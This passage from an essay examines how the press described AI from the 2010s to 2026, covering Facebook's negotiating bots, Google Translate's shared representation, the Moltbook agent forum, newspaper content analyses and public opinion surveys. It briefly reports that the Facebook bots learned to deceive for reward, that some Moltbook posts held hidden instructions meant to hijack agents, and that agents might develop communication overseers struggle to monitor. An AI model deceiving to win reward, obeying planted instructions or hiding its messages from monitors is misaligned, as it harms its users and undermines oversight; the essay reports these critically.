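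The bots drifted from English and learned to deceive because their reward depended only on points, not on English or honesty. The researchers trained against the drift because it made the bots useless for talking to people, but they presented the deception as evidence of sophisticated negotiation, and Facebook's post listed it under "Intelligent maneuvers". Lewis assured Snopes that AI systems "are always trying to achieve the goals that were given to them by people". That was true of these bots, but it is no protection if the goal leaves out something that matters.

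According to Handman, almost every sensational article mentioned the deception. Gizmodo and The Register did not mention it when they corrected that coverage. Quartz did, and suggested that the more concerning news was that the successful, English-speaking bot had learned to lie. Besides faulting the press, The Register quoted the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton's charge that corporate laboratories oversold their own work.

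### Google Translate's "own language"

Eight months earlier, Google Translate had also been described as inventing its own language, but for something quite different. In November 2016, Schuster, Johnson and Thorat reported in *Zero-Shot Translation with Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* that a network trained on Japanese–English and Korean–English examples could also translate between Japanese and Korean, a pair for which it had seen no examples. They plotted the network's internal numbers and found that sentences with the same meaning lay close together, whichever of the three languages they were in. They took this as a sign of an "interlingua", a common representation between languages. The accompanying paper, *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), uses the more cautious phrase "a form of interlingua representation".

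The next day Inquirer Technology published *Google's AI translation tool creates own secret language* (2016). Fewster (2017), a self-described non-expert, wrote in a blog post that Translate had invented a language and that "nobody told it to", then added a note admitting to anthropomorphising after specialists replied. Every neural network turns its input into internal numbers, and the interesting result was that three languages shared some of them. Translate did not send these numbers to another machine as messages, and they were not secret, since Google's engineers had just published a picture of them. *A neural interlingua for multilingual machine translation* (2018) later improved on the shared representation by adding a dedicated layer for it, which made translations between language pairs without examples significantly better. The Independent's 2017 story about the chatbots nonetheless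 described Translate as another AI that had created its own language, one that Google had "allowed" to continue.

### Moltbook, 2026

Similar headlines appeared at the end of January 2026 about Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum where AI agents post and people can only watch. Some agents appeared to discuss encrypted channels that people could not read. One technology site reported that an AI was "calling on other AIs to invent a secret language", and Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". Kahn collected these reactions for Fortune and asked Batra about them. Batra, who had since co-founded a company that makes AI agents, said it was like watching "that same movie play out over and over again".

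In 2017, training changed the bots' wording because the new wording won points, but the agents on Moltbook ran on language models with fixed parameters, so nothing they posted could train them. Kahn's explanation is that the models wrote what a bot on such a forum would plausibly write, having learned from science fiction about plotting machines and from forums where people often suggest moving to private messages. Batra called the posts "an echo of an echo of an echo" because he thought the models had probably also learned from the coverage of his own experiment.

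Kahn added that reinforcement learning plays only a tiny part in training such models. By 2026 that understated its role, but his argument depends only on the parameters being fixed. Batra expected the 2017 mechanism to return if agents kept learning by reinforcement while they worked together, and thought they might then develop ways of communicating that people would struggle to monitor.

Agents with fixed parameters can still pick up phrases from one another, because each reads earlier messages before it writes. In September 2026 the AI laboratory Emergence reported on agents in simulated towns. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), which draws on a report in the Guardian, the agents used the phrase "The ledger remembers" more than 5,000 times as a warning that the town recorded what everyone did. Nobody had given them the phrase. It is plain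 English, although Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026) made it sound like encryption. Still, a slang expert who read the transcripts compared them to *Finnegans Wake*, and people supervising such agents could struggle to follow the messages even if they saw every one.

It is also unclear how much of Moltbook's content came from the agents. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, found that in the site's first three and a half days, 34.1 per cent of messages were exact copies of viral templates and 93.5 per cent of comments got no reply, which would be unusual for a conspiracy. People could also tell their agents what to post, and *Let There Be Claws* (2026) concludes that public traces alone cannot separate human prompting from the agents' own activity. Kahn reported that a researcher had checked the three most widely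 shared screenshots about private channels and found that two were linked to people marketing AI messaging apps and the third showed a post that did not exist.

The more serious danger came from ordinary computer security problems. The agents could act on their owners' computers, and according to one analysis that Kahn cited, 2.6 per cent of posts contained hidden instructions meant to hijack the agents. The security firm Wiz found an open database containing 1.5 million access keys. Batra said he would not put OpenClaw, the software behind many of the agents, on any personal device. Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, bought Moltbook in March, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

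## What the coverage said overall and who supplied its wording

Famous stories like the cat network, the four-hour chess champion and the chatbots with their own language are a poor guide to the thousands of others. To find out what was typical, media researchers use content analysis, in which they code a sample of texts by fixed rules and count the results. Several such studies cover the 2010s, and most found that the coverage was more hopeful than fearful.

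### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched the more than 3 million articles that the *New York Times* published between January 1986 and May 2016. They extracted just over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot" and paid three Mechanical Turk workers to read each one. The workers rated each paragraph's relevance to AI and its optimism about AI's future on five-point scales. They also marked which of 15 hopes and concerns it contained, such as better health care or humans losing control of machines.

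AI's share of the newspaper's articles was lowest in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Over the 30 years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. The share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI more than tripled from its level in the 1980s. Worries about jobs also rose sharply, as did hopes for health care.

The figure on loss of control rests on little data. Workers found only 231 mentions in three decades, about eight a year. Fast and Horvitz counted a mention if just one of the three workers marked it, a rule they chose after rereading the paragraphs that workers had flagged for a different concern, military uses of AI.

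| Workers who had to agree | Flagged paragraphs that really expressed the concern | Real cases that the rule caught |
|---|---|---|
| One | 81% | 100% |
| Two | 100% | 59% |
| Three | 100% | 18% |

The top row shows 100 per cent because the researchers reread only the paragraphs that at least one worker had flagged. If workers did as well on loss of control as on killer drones, about 187 of the 231 mentions were real, and a two-vote rule would have kept about 110. But killer drones are easier to recognise, so workers may have done worse on loss of control.

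Careless rating is still an unlikely cause of the rise, since random mistakes at a steady rate would have flattened it. A bigger problem is that workers marked a concern if the paragraph contained it, whoever voiced it and however seriously. Fast and Horvitz illustrated loss of control with the film *Ex Machina*, so a film review could count as much as a scientist's warning. Similarly, they noticed that many recent articles marked for another concern, "lack of progress", were recalling the disappointments of the 1980s. The tripling shows that loss of control came up more often in the *Times*, but not that its writers thought it likely.

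Some of those mentions came from AI researchers. One example Fast and Horvitz quote is a 2009 article by John Markoff, who later reported on the cat network. It was about computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to "loss of human control". Horvitz had co-chaired the study the article described.

### Three more samples

Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, had three graduate students code 399 articles published in five American dailies between January 2009 and September 2018. They sampled the articles in proportion to how many each paper had run each year. About 53 per cent discussed at least one benefit of AI and 48 per cent at least one risk. This gap is much narrower than in the *Times* study, and chance could explain some of it, as 96 articles discussed only benefits and 89 only risks. Business was the main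 topic of 35 per cent of the articles, and threats were the main topic of about 9 per cent (34 articles).

The students also scored how concretely each article discussed the risks and benefits it raised. Articles were more concrete about misuse, job losses, privacy, ethical problems and technical shortcomings than about any benefit. They were vague about threats to human existence and about machines running out of control. Readers of these papers probably saw the idea that AI might end humanity mentioned only in passing, if at all, with no explanation of how it could happen.

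Chuan and colleagues give a total of 2,485 articles, but their figures for the five papers add up to 2,211. The difference of 274 matches the figure for the *Los Angeles Times*, so they probably added that paper twice. Two-thirds of the 2,211 articles came from the *New York Times*. The *New York Post*, the only tabloid, contributed 14.

Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen (2022), in *Where exactly between utopia and dystopia?*, studied coverage of AI and automation in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from 1985 to 2020. They used software to sort 10,089 articles into ten topics based on the words they contained, then read 1,039 of the articles to identify their frames. A frame is the angle that determines what a story treats as the problem, the cause and the remedy. The ten frames they found include "Helping hand", which presents AI as a tool that assists people, and "Gate to heaven",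 which presents it as a cure for nearly everything. "Kasparov syndrome", named after the chess champion who lost to a computer in 1997, covers stories in which machines are about to outclass people, and "Frankenstein's monster" covers stories in which machines have already taken over.

Cools and colleagues concluded that the coverage was more optimistic than pessimistic, but their results are less clear. They list "Helping hand", "Shortcoming" and "Conflict" as the three most common frames, and the last two are among the four they class as dystopian. Later they rank "Gate to heaven" above "Shortcoming", which contradicts the list. They don't report how often two readers would have chosen the same frame. They also describe coverage before 2000 as mostly dystopian, whereas Fast and Horvitz found more optimism than pessimism throughout.

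The most frightening label, "Frankenstein's monster," was especially common in articles about machines taking people's jobs, so it was milder than it sounds.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) discusses a study by Nguyen and Hekman, who used software to group 3,098 articles by vocabulary. The articles appeared in the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo* from 2010 to 2021. More than half mentioned at least one of four risks (biased data, surveillance, cybercrime and disinformation), and the tone became more critical over the decade. The list did not include loss of control, so the study cannot show whether coverage of that risk rose or fell. Ryazanov and colleagues object that the resulting "frames" are mostly subjects, such as health care, and show little about the angle a writer took.

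They also point out that the *New York Times* is the main source for most of the largest studies. It supplied all of Fast and Horvitz's articles, most of Chuan and colleagues' and a large part of the other two samples. Agreement among these studies therefore partly reflects the coverage of one newspaper.

### How hopeful coverage could still alarm people

The four studies coded attitudes, topics and risks. None counted phrases such as "taught itself" or "invented its own language", so how common those phrases were remains unknown.

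Markoff's report on the cat network was good news about a research project, and a Mechanical Turk worker would probably have rated it optimistic. But Markoff also wrote that a machine had taught itself. The rating records the writer's attitude to AI, but not how that phrase leads readers to picture the machine, and the picture can last after the optimism has faded.

Growth in coverage also affects how often readers see an idea. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 articles on AI in a year and 2 of them mention losing control of it. Some years later it runs 500, and 30 of them, or 6 per cent, mention it. A regular reader who used to see the idea about every six months now sees it about every 12 days, although most of the articles still leave it out and optimistic pieces may still outnumber pessimistic ones three to one.

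Counting articles also gives a brief about a software company's earnings the same weight as the Facebook chatbot story, which was reported around the world. The most lurid versions of that story ran in outlets such as the *Sun*, BGR and Tech Times, and none of the four samples included them. The studies are good evidence about what leading American newspapers printed and weaker evidence about what most people saw.

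Hope and fear can also come from the same belief that AI will soon be very powerful. Readers who believe it will soon cure cancer and run the economy will be frightened once they doubt that it will follow instructions.

### Where British reporters got their stories

If the press overstated what AI could do, reporters may have exaggerated what researchers told them, or they may have passed on exaggerations from researchers and companies.

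The best count of sources comes from Britain. For *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 factsheet from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, Brennen and Nielsen analysed 760 articles that six mainstream outlets published over eight months. Nearly 60 per cent covered new industry products, announcements and initiatives, on subjects ranging from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots and brain preservation.

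According to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, a third of the articles relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was nearly twice as many as relied on academics and six times as many as relied on government. Reporters often presented AI as a competent answer to public problems such as cancer, and rarely asked whether it was the best one. Brennen mentioned one likely reason, which is that news organisations had been cutting specialist science and technology reporters. General reporters with little time will find it easier to rewrite an announcement than to check it.

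Elon Musk appeared in 12 per cent of the articles, or about 90. He sold cars with a feature called Autopilot and had also called AI humanity's biggest existential threat. The count does not distinguish between these two roles, but his case shows that business leaders warned about AI as well as promoting it.

American articles also cited companies most often. Chuan and colleagues found that 65 per cent of the articles they studied cited someone from a company, 29 per cent a scientist and 24 per cent an expert from outside the sciences. These percentages are higher than the British ones partly because Chuan and colleagues counted every source in an article.

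The coverage drew on a small group of experts and reporters, so a catchy phrase could spread quickly. Ryazanov and colleagues cite another study by Brennen and others, covering 30 years of American and British news, in which the ten most-cited AI scholars took up 70 per cent of the space. Women made up 6 per cent of the experts, and scholars with industry ties got more attention than those in universities. Nguyen and Hekman found a similar concentration among writers, with one journalist, Cade Metz, writing more than 200 of their 3,098 articles.

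Source counts, however, show whom reporters relied on but not whose wording they adopted. A reporter can quote a chief executive and still describe the product soberly, or write that it taught itself without quoting anyone.

### How narrow tools came to look like one machine

Brennen returned to British news in a later paper, *What to expect when you're expecting robots*, which relies on close reading instead of counting. It argues that news outlets built up an expectation of "pseudo-artificial general intelligence". Artificial general intelligence usually means a single system with the full range of human abilities. The "pseudo" version is a loose collection of separate technologies that together seem able to solve almost any problem. The paper attributes this impression to the outlets' choice of sources and their use of comparisons.

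In 2016 and 2017, one program beat a Go champion, another translated between languages, and a third classified photographs of skin lesions about as accurately as dermatologists. A newspaper could report each accurately and call each of them "AI", and a reader might then conclude that AI can play Go, translate and diagnose cancer. That is true of AI as a research field, but it was false of any single program, because none of these programs could do what the others did.

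When an article introduces a new medical product by recalling AlphaGo's victory, it encourages readers to credit the product with something different software achieved. The choice of sources encourages the same mistake. An executive who sells one tool has an incentive to talk about what the technology will do next, while the person best placed to explain what the tool cannot do is often an academic, and reporters quoted academics less often than executives.

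Close reading of this kind depends on the judgement of whoever does it, and it cannot show how many people drew the conclusion. But it explains, as the counts do not, how articles about phones and running shoes could prepare people to believe in a general-purpose machine without mentioning one. That expectation has since come closer to the truth, as a single language model can now translate, write programs and discuss a photograph.

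### Measuring human-like wording

The nearest thing to a count of the descriptions themselves is a measure of anthropomorphism, the habit of describing non-human things as if they had human thoughts, feelings or intentions. *ANTHROSCORE* (Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024) bases this measure on the observation that English uses "he" and "she" for people and "it" for things.

One of their examples describes a machine learning model that "will start to become aware of the visual world". To score the sentence, their program blanks out the words that name the model. RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill gaps in text, then estimates how likely each possible word is to fill the gap. The program divides the total probability of "he", "she", "him" and "her" by the total probability of "it" and "its", and the score is the natural logarithm of the result.

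Cheng and colleagues do not give a score for this sentence, so the numbers here are invented. If the human pronouns add up to 12 per cent and the others to 4 per cent, the ratio is 3 and the score is ln 3, or about 1.1. A score of 0 would mean that both kinds of pronoun fit equally well. In a random sample of 300 real sentences about technology, the average score was −3.28, meaning that "it" fitted about 27 times better than "he" or "she" on average.

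Cheng and colleagues scored how anthropomorphic the language was in about 600,000 abstracts of computer science and statistics papers, and in the headlines and opening lines of 13,719 news articles that cited those papers. The headlines were more anthropomorphic than the abstracts in each of the ten largest research fields, and the gap remained when the researchers compared the news only with the papers it cited. Scores for papers rose between 2007 and 2023, but scores for headlines showed no statistically significant increase.

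This supports the complaint that the press makes software sound more human than researchers do, though with several qualifications:

- The program looked for only eight kinds of thing: algorithms, systems, models, approaches, networks, software, architectures and frameworks. Headlines about "robots", "bots" or "machines" did not count unless they also used one of those words.
- That left about 3,000 news sentences, against 950,000 from the abstracts. A modest rise in headlines could have gone undetected.
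- The score reflects how a sentence is built, not what it claims. One of the high-scoring examples states that language models "don't actually think". One of the low-scoring ones describes DeepMind as a pioneer in making models that mimic human cognition.
- Ordinary technical vocabulary raises the score. "Learn" is among the verbs most typical of high-scoring abstracts, although the two researchers who checked the method by hand had decided that a model "learning" patterns from data was not anthropomorphic.

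Headlines are also short. An abstract typically begins with "we propose a model", where the researchers are the subject. A headline has little room for them, so the software becomes the subject. The verbs in the news sample fit this explanation. "Beat", "fool" and "hire" were typical of high-scoring sentences, and "develop", "build" and "use" of low-scoring ones. Trimming "Researchers build a system that beats champions" to "System beats champions" adds no false claim but removes the people, which is the omission that Johnson and Verdicchio called sociotechnical blindness.

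### What researchers and companies supplied

During the chatbot panic, the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton accused corporate laboratories of overselling their work, and Facebook's inflated claims about its negotiating bots support his accusation.

A year later, Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt complained more broadly about research papers in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018). One of the four trends they criticised was the misuse of language, in particular "suggestive definitions", where a researcher gives a technical method a name whose everyday meaning implies something no one has argued for. Their examples include "reading comprehension" for a kind of test and "curiosity" and "fear" for training methods. "Curiosity" can mean that a program earns extra reward when it wrongly predicts what will happen next. "Fear" was a penalty for approaching situations that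 had ended badly, and Lipton had used that name in a paper of his own.

Such names are hard to get rid of. Lipton and Steinhardt argued that once a term has a technical meaning, later authors will confuse readers whether they use it or replace it. They accepted that human comparisons can be a source of ideas, but wanted researchers to qualify them. They were also wary of claims to have matched human experts. A program that equals dermatologists on a fixed set of photographs is doing a much narrower job than a dermatologist, who has to deal with whatever problems patients bring in.

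Lipton and Steinhardt were repeating an old warning. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott advised colleagues who had named part of a program "UNDERSTAND" to rename it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something. Lipton and Steinhardt chose their examples to make a point and did not count them, so their paper shows that the practice existed but not how common it was. Cheng and colleagues later found rising scores in abstracts, which suggests that the practice was spreading.

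The stories in the earlier sections allow a rough check on who contributed what.

| Story | What the researchers or the company supplied | What reporters and headline writers added |
|---|---|---|
| Google's cat network, 2012 | "Invented the concept of a cat"; the technical term "unsupervised" | "Taught itself"; "no human supervision" |
| Google Translate, 2016 | "Interlingua" | A "secret language" |
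| Nvidia's car, 2016–17 | A plain account of edited footage and calculated corrections | "Taught itself to drive"; control of the brakes |
| DeepCoder, 2017 | A plain account of a search through small programs | "Stealing" code |
| Facebook's chatbots, 2017 | "Their own language" | Panic, an emergency shutdown and Skynet |
| AlphaZero, 2017 | "Tabula rasa"; the four-hour figure | Mastery of chess in that time |
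| Tesla's cars, from 2015 | "Autopilot"; "full self-driving" | Little, since the product names were exaggerated already |

In five of these seven cases, the people who built the system, or the company behind it, supplied the words or figures that made the story striking. Nvidia's engineers and DeepCoder's researchers wrote soberly, and the overstatement came afterwards. The seven cases are a selection of famous stories, so the proportion means little. Reporters seldom made up a technical achievement, but they added claims that a system had acted independently, as in the car that taught itself, or had a motive, as in the stories of theft and secrecy.

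### Distortion or supply?

There is evidence both for blaming journalists and for blaming researchers and companies. The case against journalists includes the gap between headlines and abstracts, and DeepCoder, whose researchers had to correct a claim they never made. But industry sources dominated the coverage, and Facebook used the phrase "their own language" before it appeared in headlines, which supports blaming researchers and companies.

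The gap that Cheng and colleagues measured between papers and newspaper stories cannot show where an exaggeration enters, because a university press office or company often publishes its own summary in between, and reporters may never open the paper. Finding out requires comparing the paper, the summary and the news story for the same piece of research.

In a 2014 study in the *BMJ*, Petroc Sumner and colleagues at Cardiff University compared 462 press releases on health research from leading British universities with the papers behind them and the resulting news stories. One common exaggeration was to present a correlation as cause and effect. When the press release did this, 81 per cent of the news stories did too, compared with 18 per cent when the press release was careful. The study was observational, so press officers and journalists may have been independently prone to exaggerate the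 same subjects. But the difference is large enough to suggest that much of what looked like distortion by journalists came from the press releases.

None of the studies of AI coverage above made that comparison, and AI in the 2010s may have differed from health research because companies had products to sell and made some announcements directly to the public. On the available evidence, the supply account better explains the hopeful exaggeration and the human vocabulary, because companies gained from the exaggeration and researchers used the vocabulary among themselves. The distortion account better explains the fear, because no laboratory gained from a headline about Skynet, and the chatbot story became more menacing as one outlet rewrote another.

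Facebook and the reporters both bear some responsibility for the wording, whichever of them supplied it. Facebook could have guessed what headline writers would do with an announcement that its bots "developed their own language", and reporters could have asked what the bots were rewarded for. The researcher Lucy Obozintsev tested by experiment whether wording from either source changed what readers believed. Some of the same terms later appeared in policy papers.

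### Coverage since ChatGPT

The studies of the 2010s stop before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Ryazanov and colleagues compared coverage in the six months before and after the release, using 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, eight American, five British and five Indian. The sites include the *Sun*, the *Daily Mail* and the *New York Post*, a kind of paper missing from the earlier samples, but not the *New York Times*, which has a paywall.

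Software sorted the 49,120 sentences about AI by the kind of situation they described. A sentence in which artists warn against AI images, for instance, counts as a warning, with the artists as its speakers. Coverage rose tenfold after the release, though the true increase could be somewhat smaller because Ryazanov and colleagues found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages. Experts and political leaders became more central to the coverage, and writers linked AI more closely with danger. The kinds of threat and the human qualities that writers attributed to AI also changed.

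Coverage stayed positive overall even as talk of danger increased. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024), an analysis of English-language articles from 703 outlets, found that the tone was generally optimistic but more reserved on regulation and security. Fast and Horvitz had found a similar pattern, with specific fears rising while coverage remained hopeful on the whole.

The wording of research papers has also kept changing. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, adapted the earlier measure to count abstracts with at least one sentence in which "he" or "she" fitted better than "it". Among computer science papers that mentioned a system, network or model, the share rose from 34 per cent in January 2023 to 40 per cent in December 2024. Among papers on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, it rose from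 just over 40 per cent to 48 per cent. Part of the rise could come from longer abstracts, which have more sentences that might qualify. Researchers now also supply words such as "hallucination", for a false answer that a model gives with apparent confidence, which newspapers have adopted unchanged.

Some of this language has a better basis than it had in 2012. The cat network produced signals that researchers had to search for, whereas a chatbot answers questions and follows instructions. Cheng and colleagues describe a double bind in which human metaphors mislead people about these systems, but people are meant to address the systems as if they were human. At the time, telling a system to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks. A rising score may therefore reflect a change in the machines as well as in the writing about them, and the measure cannot distinguish the two.

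## What the public believed, and whether coverage caused it

Writers on AI often confuse how alarmed people were in the 2010s with whether the press's descriptions alarmed them. Opinion surveys can measure the alarm, within limits, but surveys alone cannot show whether the press caused it, because people who had never read a story about AI may have been just as worried as those who had.

### Europeans and robots

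The longest series of answers comes from the Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey. In 2012, 2014 and 2017, interviewers asked about 27,000 people each time, face to face, for their general view of robots, from very positive to very negative. They first defined a robot as a machine that helps people with everyday tasks "without constant guidance or instruction", and gave examples that included a helper on the factory floor and a robot cleaner.

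In the first survey, 70 per cent had a positive view, according to a European Commission memo (2012). Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU but declining* reported that the figure was 64 per cent by late 2014. Answers to two other questions changed less. Their 2014 figures come from a Commission official's slides (Juretzki, in *Fresh Eurobarometer on Robotics*), and the later ones from the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025).

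| | 2012 | 2014 | 2017 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive view | 70% | 64% | 61% | 62% |
| Agree that the technology needs careful management | 91% | 89% | 88% | 84% |
| Agree that it steals jobs | 70% | 70% | 72% | 66% |

The figures in the top row are not strictly comparable across years because the questions changed. From 2017 they covered artificial intelligence as well as robots, and in 2024 they were about the use of both at work. Still, nine in ten Europeans wanted careful management before most of the famous AI stories appeared, and the share did not grow afterwards.

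In *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, Gnambs and Appel combined the answers of 80,396 people from the first three surveys. They added up the answers to three questions to make a score from 0 to 9 (most favourable). The average fell from 6.20 in 2012 to 6.01 in 2014 and 5.79 in 2017, a drop of about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread around the average). They also compared how comfortable people felt, again from 0 to 9, with robots in particular jobs.

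| | 2012 | 2014 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot assisting you at work | 5.09 | 5.00 | 4.17 |
| A robot performing a medical operation on you | 2.90 | 2.99 | 3.19 |
| Robots caring for elderly and infirm people | not asked | 3.44 | 3.34 |
| Travelling in a driverless car | not asked | 2.71 | 2.87 |

Europeans disliked the idea of driverless cars in both 2014 and 2017, but slightly less in 2017, even though Joshua Brown had died in a Tesla in between. They also grew a little more comfortable with robot surgery, but their attitudes to robots at work worsened markedly. If talk of autonomous, self-taught machines had been frightening people, attitudes to driverless cars and robot surgery should have worsened at least as much. Worry about jobs fits the pattern better.

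### What people thought AI was

Alarm about a technology also depends on what people think it is. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, commissioned the polling company Ipsos MORI to study this, and the results were published as *Public views of Machine Learning* (2017). Interviewers questioned 978 people in their homes between 22 January and 8 February 2016, a month before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. Only 9 per cent had heard the term "machine learning", according to the University of Oxford's *Machine learning requires careful stewardship says Royal Society*, but DataEthics notes that 76 per cent had heard of computers that can recognise speech and answer questions.

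The people questioned split evenly between those who thought the benefits outweighed the risks and those who thought the opposite. The company also held weekend discussions in Birmingham and London and evening groups in Oxford and Huddersfield. The four main kinds of risk participants named were that the technology could harm them, replace them, restrict them or make their dealings with others less personal. They showed little interest in how machine learning works. They asked who was using it and why, and cared whether a machine would make an autonomous decision and how serious the consequences could be. Phrases like "taught itself" describe how a system works, so they may matter less to the public than to the specialists who complain about them.

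In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) asked a nationally representative sample of the British public what AI was. They judged 42 per cent of the answers plausible, while 25 per cent of people thought it meant robots. They then asked how people felt about eight common stories about AI's future, four hopeful and four fearful. Only two caused more excitement than concern, those in which AI makes life easier or longer. Many people also felt that they had no influence over how the technology developed.

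The Center for the Governance of AI, then part of the University of Oxford, surveyed 2,000 American adults through YouGov between 6 and 14 June 2018. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, report that 41 per cent supported developing AI and 22 per cent opposed it. Most people recognised virtual assistants and driverless cars as AI, but fewer than half recognised Google Search or Netflix's recommendations. So many people used AI daily without calling it that, and applied the term mainly to machines that talk or move.

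Zhang and Dafoe also asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do almost every economically relevant task better than the typical person. The median respondent gave it a 54 per cent chance of arriving by 2028. This looked like a product of hype at the time, because many AI researchers expected it decades later. The public's guess no longer looks foolish beside the AI Futures Project's forecasts of late 2026.

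In *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang (2021) reviewed surveys from around the world and concluded that the public, unlike AI researchers, tends to think of AI in human terms. Critics of the press would expect this, but people could also have formed that view by watching films about robots or hearing Siri answer their questions.

### A threat to the human race?

The most useful source on public worry about human extinction is a telephone poll of 1,005 American adults that Monmouth University conducted from 30 March to 2 April 2015. Interviewers asked how worried people were that AI machines might one day threaten "the existence of the human race". Sixteen per cent were very worried and 28 per cent somewhat worried, 44 per cent in all. The total was 54 per cent among people with a high school education or less and 28 per cent among college graduates.

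Monmouth University (2023) asked 805 adults the same question at the end of January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT. The share who were worried had risen from 44 per cent in 2015 to 55 per cent, and the share who were very worried had risen from 16 to 25 per cent. The margins of error were 3.1 points in 2015 and 5.7 in 2023, so chance is unlikely to explain the 11-point rise.

Other pollsters used other words and got other numbers.

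| Survey | Who answered | The question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth, spring 2015 | 1,005 Americans | How worried are you that AI machines could threaten the existence of the human race? | 44% very or somewhat worried |
| British Science Association, 2016 | British adults | Is AI a threat to humanity's future? | 36% yes |
| Zhang and Dafoe, June 2018 | 2,000 Americans | What would be the overall effect of high-level machine intelligence? | 12% extremely bad, possibly human extinction |
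| Monmouth, January 2023 | 805 Americans | The same as in 2015 | 55% very or somewhat worried |
| YouGov, spring 2023 | 20,810 Americans | How concerned are you that AI will cause the end of the human race? | 46% very or somewhat concerned |

The British figure is from Robohub's *New survey on public attitudes towards robots*, and the last row is from YouGov. Zhang and Dafoe's figure is the lowest because their respondents had to pick one expected outcome from a range, and people can worry about a disaster without expecting it. Monmouth's figure for January 2023 is nine points higher than YouGov's from a few months later, a gap nearly as large as the change Monmouth found over eight years. Showing that alarm rose or fell therefore requires surveys that ask the same question in the same way.

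Monmouth could make one comparison with the 1980s, because the polling company Cambridge Reports had asked Americans in 1987 whether AI would do more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each.

| | 1987 | 2015 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More good than harm | 20% | 11% | 9% |
| Equal amounts | 29% | 43% | 46% |
| More harm than good | 39% | 42% | 41% |

Pessimists were about as common in 1987, long before deep learning, as in 2015 or 2023. Over that period, optimists became less common and more people expected mixed effects. Most of the public's pessimism therefore predates the coverage of the 2010s, which makes it hard to blame that coverage for it.

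### The newest figures

A Pew Research Center survey in June 2025 found that 50 per cent of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. In 2021, 37 per cent had been more concerned. Nearly all of the increase came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after ChatGPT appeared, and the figure has hardly moved since.

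These numbers cannot extend the Monmouth series, because someone can worry about cheating in schools and never think about extinction. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cannot extend it either. It found that Americans expected AI to destroy jobs, although workers did not think their own would disappear. A British study from 2026 covers fears that pollsters in the 2010s did not ask about. According to Computing's *UK public gripped by fear over AI's impact on jobs*, one in five people thought AI would eliminate jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest, as did one in three university students.

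Two pollsters each repeated a question about jobs that they had asked in the 2010s. Monmouth University found no real change among Americans. In 2015, 72 per cent thought that machines able to think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy, and 73 per cent thought so in 2023. In the Eurobarometer, the share of Europeans who agreed that robots and AI would destroy more jobs than they created fell from 74 per cent in 2017 to 66 per cent in 2024. The 2024 figure comes from interviews with 26,415 people in April and May, when chatbots were already in wide use. But the share who thought the latest digital technologies were good for the economy also fell over those seven years, by 13 points to 62 per cent.

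*What does the public think about AI?*, a review of American and British opinion by the Center for the Governance of AI, concludes that both publics may lean towards concern, but that results vary between surveys and many people hold mixed views. Much the same was true in the 2010s. Large minorities were worried about extinction when pollsters raised it, while majorities in Europe liked robots and wanted them supervised.

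### Why a trend cannot settle the cause

Even if public worry had risen from 2012 to 2019 in step with the number of articles about self-taught machines, the articles might not have contributed to it. In those years cinemas showed *Her*, *Transcendence*, *Ex Machina*, a new *Terminator* and an *Avengers* film whose villain is an artificial intelligence. Famous people warned that AI could lead to disaster. The technology also moved from laboratories into phones, cars and warehouses, and some people learned about it by working beside it.

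Gnambs and Appel offered an explanation of the decline in Europe that gives the press no special role. They borrowed it from the psychologist Neal Miller, who in 1944 described how people respond to something both attractive and threatening. The attraction is stronger while the thing is far away, but the wish to avoid it takes over as it comes closer. As robots got closer, attitudes should therefore have cooled. This would account for the fall in comfort with robots at work, but not for the slight warming towards driverless cars, which were getting closer too.

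The dates also fit poorly with an explanation based on press descriptions. The largest fall in positive views of robots, six points, came between the 2012 and 2014 surveys. The 2014 survey took place in December, the month of Hawking's BBC interview, so his remark could have affected some of the answers, but AlphaGo's victory was more than a year away. The 2017 survey took place in March, four months before the chatbot panic and nine before AlphaZero. Zhang and Dafoe surveyed people after both, but had no earlier round with the same questions. None of these surveys measured opinion just before and just after the most lurid headlines of the decade.

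Differences between countries don't show whether coverage caused the change either. Attitudes toward robots worsened most in the countries that had liked them best, by 0.41 standard deviations in Sweden and 0.28 in Denmark, and barely moved in Italy or Portugal. Connecting this pattern with the press would require comparing Swedish newspapers with Italian ones, but the main studies of coverage examined American, British and Indian outlets.

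### Did people who followed the news worry more?

The Monmouth poll allows a better test than a trend does, because interviewers asked people how much they had read or heard about recent developments in AI. If coverage was frightening people, those who had heard a lot should have been the most worried.

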